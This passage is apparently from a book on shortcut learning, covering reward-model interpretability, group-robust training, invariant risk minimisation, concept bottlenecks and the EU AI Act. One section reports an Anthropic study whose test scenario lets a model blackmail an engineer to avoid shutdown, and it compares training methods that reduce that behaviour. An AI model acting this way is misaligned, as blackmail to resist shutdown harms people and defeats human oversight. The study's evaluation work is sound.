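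The collections contradict one another. Users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, voted against refusals even when the request was toxic, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators preferred responses that refused to help with something illegal. Developers often mix such collections when they train a model.

Movva and colleagues found that a simple model using only the sparse features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text. Some annotators in Community Alignment had written down the reasons for their choices. A language model judged that the reason matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

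In the strongest check, the researchers swapped the winner and the loser in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature. A reward model trained on the original choices picked the safe answer in 8.9% of cases on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. A model trained after the swap picked it in 46.2% of cases, with no measurable loss in other abilities. The feature had evidently identified the examples that made the model unsafe.

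The descriptions still need a person's judgment. When the researchers read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. The result alone could suggest that the annotators disliked environmentalism, though three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model might still learn to penalise the subject everywhere. Movva and colleagues note that their features only correlate with people's choices, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature caused the choices. They also warn that a short description rarely captures everything that activates a feature.

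An autoencoder can also become part of the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, inserted one halfway up a language model, discarded the layers above it and computed the score as

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

This is again w · φ(x), but the learned features now have at least tentative names. For instance, feature 58,353 has a positive weight, and GPT-4o described it as technical or analytical content such as calculations and programming. A reviewer can now ask whether an answer deserves credit for such content. But the description doesn't show whether the feature responds only to correct calculations or to anything that looks like a calculation.

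### Autoencoders against simpler methods

Several papers in 2026 questioned how much sparse autoencoders add. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary ones with versions whose encoder W or decoder D kept its random values throughout training. A common test measures how well a few of an autoencoder's features predict a known concept. With five features, the partly random versions scored within 3% to 8% of the fully trained ones. Another version, whose directions could move only slightly from their random values, reconstructed the model's activity about as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

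If directions that are mostly random score nearly as well, the usual evidence, a good score, can't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network relies on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders that behave alike can contain different features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that autoencoders and linear probes both fail at compositional generalisation, which means handling familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a cow on sand.

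Ordinary probes can also find things that autoencoders miss. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a network trained on particle detector data. A linear probe could predict errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single autoencoder feature passed the researchers' tests for predicting them.

The same paper argues in defence of the autoencoder that the two methods have different purposes. A probe is trained with labels to predict one concept as accurately as possible, while an autoencoder splits up the activity without labels. In another comparison, principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, combined two properties of the detector's signals in a single direction, but the autoencoder separated them.

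The defence seems right within its limits. A developer who suspects that a model uses the hospital should train a probe for it, and should not be reassured if the hospital is missing from an autoencoder's list of features. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to suspect. Movva and colleagues used one this way and, more importantly, tested their findings against evidence that had not been given to the autoencoder.

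### Preferences in sentences

A person's choice between two options rarely reveals the reason for it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Brown's small classes are a more likely reason than its place in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible explanation.

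Their method first has a language model write reasons for choosing either option in many pairs and condense them into 10 or 15 dimensions. For films, one dimension is emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* at the low end and *The Color Purple* at the high end. The language model then compares options along each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the embedding that best matches those comparisons. A preference model restricted to these directions produces conclusions that can be written as sentences, such as that someone loves emotional films. After each choice, the person can confirm, remove or change these conclusions, and the edits adjust the preference model's weights.

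Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449, and registered their plans in advance. The model predicted new choices better when restricted to the named directions than when restricted to random ones. People's edits could raise accuracy further, and in direct comparisons people preferred the profiles the method had inferred.

The named directions covered only 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for chatbot answers. Leaving out the remaining variation can help when each person makes few choices. But a language model asked for sensible reasons is unlikely to suggest alphabetical order, so this method would be a poor way to discover that an existing model uses alphabetical order.

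### Testing an explanation by rewriting the answer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of an already trained reward model's preferences by editing the answers it scored. A language model reads two answers and proposes why the reward model preferred one of them, for example because it ends with a summary. The method then adds a summary to the lower-scoring answer and removes the one in the higher-scoring answer, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. He, Wu and colleagues then trained the explaining model to prefer explanations that had passed both tests over ones that had not.

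The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both tests for three reward models. Contrastive Explanations is an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The last column gives the best of three versions of RewardExplainer.

| Reward model | Contrastive Explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
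| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

Even the best version failed at least one test more than half the time. Some of those failures may come from clumsy rewriting, since it is hard to remove a summary without changing anything else. Still, GPT-4o's explanations failed about two times in three. A fluent explanation of why a model preferred an answer is therefore poor evidence until someone changes the answer and scores it again.

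### Searching embeddings for shortcuts

Other tools automate the search for shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods in one program. It checks whether an attribute, such as a patient's sex, can still be decoded from an embedding after allowing for the diagnosis. The researchers ran 13 of the methods on embeddings from two collections of chest X-rays, using seven networks for the first collection and four for the second.

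Three of the methods reported a shortcut every time they were run on artificial embeddings that contained none, so the last column of the table below omits them.

| Collection and attribute | Alarms from 13 methods | Alarms from the other 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 6 to 8 | 3 to 5 |
| CheXpert, age and race | 6 to 7 | 3 to 4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age and race | 5 | 2 |

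Cajas and colleagues recommend relying on agreement between methods. On the artificial data, requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree removed all the false alarms. But that rule would have missed a weak shortcut, which shifted some of the numbers by a fifth of a standard deviation and set off only five methods. The counts are also crude. For each network, exactly the same methods raised an alarm for age as for race, which the researchers attribute to thresholds that hide real differences.

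An alarm shows only that an attribute can be decoded, so someone still has to find out whether a diagnosis depends on it. Most of these methods also need the attribute's value for every image. They would have missed the blue padding on the aeroplane photographs because nobody had recorded it.

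## Can developers put their intentions back in?

A single weight seldom controls an unintended feature in a network, so developers who find one usually have to change the training to remove it. This requires them to express what the model should use. They can label the cases where a correlation breaks, collect data from several places, edit examples, list the concepts the model may use, or write out their reasons in sentences.

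### Labelling the groups

The standard test for such methods is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
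|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

About 95% of the pictures of each kind of bird show it on its usual background, the same share as in the cow and camel collection. The developer states her intention by labeling each picture with its background as well as its bird.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the pictures. Group-robust training (group DRO, for "distributionally robust optimisation") minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

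minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

In the cow and camel example, the background rule had an average error of 5% and the shape rule 8%, so ordinary training favours the background rule. The background rule's worst-group error was 100% and the shape rule's was 8%, so the new objective favours the shape rule.

A large network can make this objective ineffective by memorising the training pictures. Once it fits them all, the loss is near zero in all four groups, so reducing the worst group's loss further changes the network almost not at all. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried weight decay 10,000 times stronger than usual, and stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new Waterbirds pictures.

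| Training settings | Ordinary objective | Worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Preventing memorisation made ordinary training much worse, because a network that can't fit every picture loses accuracy on the 56 waterbirds on land. With the worst-group objective, it loses some accuracy on the common groups instead. On the celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either objective at the usual settings, but the new objective reached 86.7% with strong weight decay and 88.3% with early stopping.

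Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With strong weight decay, the drop was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. The amount added is about eight times larger for the group of 56 waterbirds on land than for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land.

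### Retraining one layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a method that needs much less computation. They train the network as usual, then discard the last layer, w, and fit a new one on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from every group, leaving the feature map φ unchanged. For Waterbirds, they took the balanced pictures from the validation set, which has 1,199 pictures according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

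The table shows worst-group accuracy on four tasks.

| Task | Unwanted cue | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour in portraits | Gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of groups such as Muslims | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

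The gain comes with some loss of accuracy on the ordinary mix of cases. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps identify a bird when 95% of birds appear on their usual one.

The cow and camel calculation shows how a new last layer can be enough. With φ(x) = (b, s), training on the original collection gave the background a weight of ln 19 = 2.94 and shape a weight of 2.44. In a balanced set, half the cows stand on grass and half on sand, so grass multiplies the odds of "cow" by 1, and the background's weight becomes ln 1 = 0. Shape keeps its weight of 2.44. A cow on sand used to score −0.50 and now scores +2.44, although φ hasn't changed. If training had left s out of φ, no choice of w could have recovered it.

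To check whether the networks had learned the intended feature, Kirichenko and colleagues tested them on birds against plain grey. A network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained on a version where every bird was on its usual background, scored 38.4% on the normal pictures and 94.0% on the grey ones. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

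These networks had trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so they probably already had useful features for birds. Pictures with a digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half, like those Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias, are a better test of what biased data can teach. Kirichenko and colleagues could decode the vehicle almost as well as if the network had trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, but not when it matched in all of them. With a perfect match, they got better results when the bottom half showed something easier, such as another digit. A few exceptions in the training data may therefore be enough for a network to learn the intended feature, even if the network hardly uses that feature.

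In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then asked whether group-robust training produces better features or only better weights on them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group-robust training. After they fitted a new last layer to each network, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%, so nearly all the advantage of group-robust training had come from how the last layer weighted the features. The same was true across their six datasets, where no specialised method led by more than 1 or 2 points once the last layer was retrained. Changing the network and its pretraining made more difference, and a newer design with a retrained last layer reached 97% on Waterbirds.

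Refitting only the last layer can't correct everything. Doing this to an ImageNet network with the repainted pictures from the texture experiments raised its share of shape answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81% that came from training a whole network on them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They concluded that it can help the group on which the model does worst, but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

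### Comparing environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in the paper that introduced the cow and camel example. The developer divides the training data into parts, called environments, by where or how it was collected, without having to label backgrounds. IRM then searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

Suppose that cows stand on grass and camels on sand in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The best weight for the background is ln(80/20) = 1.39 in the first country and ln(90/10) = 2.20 in the second. The best weight for shape is 2.44 in both. A feature map that includes the background therefore has no single w that is best in both countries, but one that contains only shape does. IRM makes this a condition:

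minimise over φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w · φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w · φ) in every environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The condition is hard to enforce directly, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They let φ produce the final score by itself, multiply that score by a dummy weight w fixed at 1, and minimise

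Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · φ) at w = 1)² ]

If the slope in some environment isn't zero, making all the scores there larger or smaller would lower the loss, so the classifier isn't the best one for that environment. The constant λ sets how much a nonzero slope counts compared with accuracy.

The test of IRM used red and green digits like those in the gradient starvation experiments, again with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

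| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) largely stopped the network from using the colour of the digits. Turning the digits grey worked better, but a developer would only do that if they already suspected that the network was relying on colour.

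IRM depends on which correlations differ between environments. If cows stood on grass in 95% of photographs from both countries, the background's best weight would be 2.94 in each, and IRM would not penalize its use. If one country's photographers stood further away, shape might be less reliable there, and IRM would then penalize the use of shape.

Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), later ran a much larger comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image collections, using the same networks and tuning effort for each method. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. They partly attribute ordinary training's strong results to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation, which they regard as a way of removing features.

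| Test | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven collections | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Wild animals at new camera sites | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Coloured digits, settings chosen on training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Coloured digits, settings chosen on the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

(The scores for coloured digits are higher than 17.1% because they average the results from holding out each environment in turn.) IRM's advantage on the digits appears only in the last row, where the developer chose the settings, such as λ, using data from the test environment. A developer who has only the training environments will usually keep the settings that score best there. Using colour raises that score, so this method tends to reject the settings that make IRM discard colour.

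Later comparisons have mostly agreed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several in which ordinary training was hard to beat, and a theoretical result that under common assumptions nothing can fundamentally outperform it. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with eight newer methods (not including IRM) for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They call the gains marginal, which is fair for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but less so for diagnosing faults in motors, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. A method that led on several tests with kitchen videos came last on the motors. Networks trained on the motors' test conditions reached 99.9%, so even the best method closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary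 training and those networks.

### Editing the training data

A developer can also break a correlation by producing the missing examples. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this for chest X-rays in *RoentMod*. Their program uses an image generator to edit a real X-ray according to a written instruction, such as to add fluid in the lungs, while keeping the patient's other anatomy. The developer uses the difference between the two images to express the intention that the label for one disease should change and the others should not.

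Two radiologists checked 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested finding appeared 89% to 99% of the time. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the program added them less reliably.

They first used the edits to test existing models. Adding one disease to a clear X-ray also raised the models' predictions for unrelated diseases. In Ark+, a model trained on several X-ray collections, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models had apparently learned that a patient with one visible disease is likely to have others. That is true of hospital patients in general, but it doesn't show that a particular X-ray contains, for example, a hernia.

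Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on real NIH X-rays and edited copies of them, and compared it with a public model trained only on the real ones. The table gives the AUC on new NIH images and on images from PadChest, a collection their model had not trained on.

| Finding | NIH, real only | NIH, with edits | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
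| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Most of the gains were much smaller on PadChest, and the score for lung masses fell slightly. Some of the improvement may also come from other differences between the two models' training. Ark+ did better than the new model on five of the six findings in PadChest, with an AUC of 0.877 for pneumonia, so training on a wider range of data may help more than editing a narrow dataset.

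The edits introduced their own assumptions. When asked to add some other disease, the program also enlarged the heart in at least a third of cases, so a model that then predicted an enlarged heart might have been right. Because each edit was meant to add only one disease, the new model learned to underpredict a disease when another was present, the reverse of the original shortcut.

### Naming the permitted features

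A concept bottleneck model comes closest to the old hand-written feature list. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have named, such as "has a hump", and the final classifier receives only those predictions. The formula is again w · φ(x), but a person chooses what each entry of φ should mean and a learned function computes it. A user can look at the predicted concepts for one picture, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes.

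Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their model restricted to ten clinical concepts graded arthritis in knee X-rays slightly more accurately than an ordinary network. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the study whose pictures seemed to reveal who drank beer. They also trained models to name bird species, using the photographs from which Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds. Restricting the model to 112 concepts, such as wing colour, reduced accuracy from about 82% to 80%, or to 76% when the researchers trained the concept predictor and the final classifier separately. The loss of accuracy thus depends on how much of the task the named concepts cover. Someone also has to label the concepts in the training pictures, which is much more work than labelling species.

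Some of the difference between 80% and 76% may come from leakage, in which the concept scores carry information that their names don't mention. Suppose "has a hump" is a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as yes:

| Photograph | Score for "has a hump" |
|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.1 |
| Cow on sand | 0.4 |
| Camel on grass | 0.6 |
| Camel on sand | 0.9 |

Every answer is correct, so a test of the concept shows no errors. But the score also reveals the background, and a classifier trained on it can become less confident about cows on sand. When both parts of the network train together, the loss rewards this leak as long as the background helps to predict the label. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in this example, but with many concepts, even rounded answers could together encode something else.

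Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied the idea to the reward models used to train chatbots. Their model scores an answer on ten concepts, including correctness, honesty and verbosity, and combines the scores with weights that depend on the request. A developer can therefore see whether the model rewards an answer for being long. To reduce the number of labels needed, the method selects only the concept labels expected to reduce its uncertainty most. It learned the concepts faster than with randomly chosen labels, and predicted preferences about as well. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the model learned GPT-4o's judgments of concepts such as honesty rather than people's.

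### Features and reasons in words

Language models have made it practical to state intentions in ordinary sentences. Wojtowicz and colleagues let people edit a preference model this way, and other researchers have had language models write features as code. In *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (2023), Hollmann, Müller and Hutter describe CAAFE, a system that gives a language model a description of a table and its columns. The model writes a few lines of Python that compute a new column, with a comment explaining why the column should help. CAAFE runs the code and keeps the column if accuracy improves on held-out rows. The system raised the average AUC over 14 datasets from 0.798 to 0.822.

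The resulting features are like hand-written ones in nearly every respect, except that no person wrote them. A loan officer can read and object to both the code and the comment. She should trust the code more than the comment, because the system keeps a column if it raises accuracy, even if the comment's reason for it is wrong. This approach helps less with photographs, because neither people nor language models can write a short formula for detecting a hump.

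Developers of chatbots use language more directly, by training models on text about how to behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with a test that puts a model in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They compared several kinds of training on older versions of the company's Claude models:

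| Training material | Result |
|---|---|
| Dilemmas resembling the test | Better scores on the test, but not on separate audits |
| Conversations in which the model advises people on ethical dilemmas | Misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero |
| Documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, with stories about AIs that behave well | Misbehaviour on the test fell by more than two-thirds |

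The constitution sets out how Claude should act and why. The first row looks like shortcut learning. A model can score well on familiar dilemmas by recognising that kind of story, much as a network can recognise a cow by the grass around it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught the model ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. This is still a hypothesis, because the advice also differed from the test cases in other ways, such as who faced the dilemma.

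None of this training guarantees a model's behavior the way HOG's code guaranteed its treatment of hue, so a model trained on explanations of why blackmail is wrong can still blackmail someone.

### Knowing what to look for

Most of these methods require a developer to identify the unwanted feature in advance, whichever of the four grounds she has for rejecting it. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, had to know each bird's background before they could form the groups.

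Some methods train without group labels by guessing which examples are exceptions, for instance by picking those that a first network gets wrong. One of them, Just Train Twice, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all such methods still use group labels to choose their settings. These labels are in the validation set, so the developer still needs to know which groups to label. IRM needs less specific knowledge, but its result on coloured digits depended on seeing the test environment.

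With concept bottlenecks and written reasons, developers list the features they want rather than the ones they don't, which may be easier. Unwanted features can still affect the model through leakage or through the cues it uses to determine when a reason applies.

A developer who has found the unwanted feature still has to choose a method, and the published comparisons conflict on which to use. In the comparison by Bell and colleagues, last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds but second from last on NICO++. Across their benchmarks, a few methods combined high worst-group accuracy with little variation. These included group-robust training and two very simple methods, one that shows the model the rare groups more often and one that gives them more weight in the loss.

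Bell and colleagues recommend that developers measure K, an estimate of how much the correlation adds to the difficulty of a task, on their own data, then use whichever method did best on the benchmark with the most similar K. In five of eight trials, this did at least as well as picking the method with the best average. The gains were usually small, and in one trial the recommended method scored 7.7 points lower (72.3% against 80.0%). Calculating K also requires group labels, so it can't help with a correlation that nobody has noticed.

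### Assumptions that the law requires in writing

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this documentation compulsory. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems trained on data, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must formulate their assumptions, in particular about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and examine the data for possible biases. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them.

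These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for hiring, credit and the other uses the Act lists. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028.

A duty of this kind would have helped with Amazon's recruiting tool. Its developers would have had to write down what the past résumés were supposed to represent, and a colleague could have disputed an answer such as "what a good candidate looks like" before training began. The duty would have helped less with the kidney model. Its developers could have accurately stated that the records represent patients' blood tests without anyone realizing that the time of each test also indicated what the staff were worried about.
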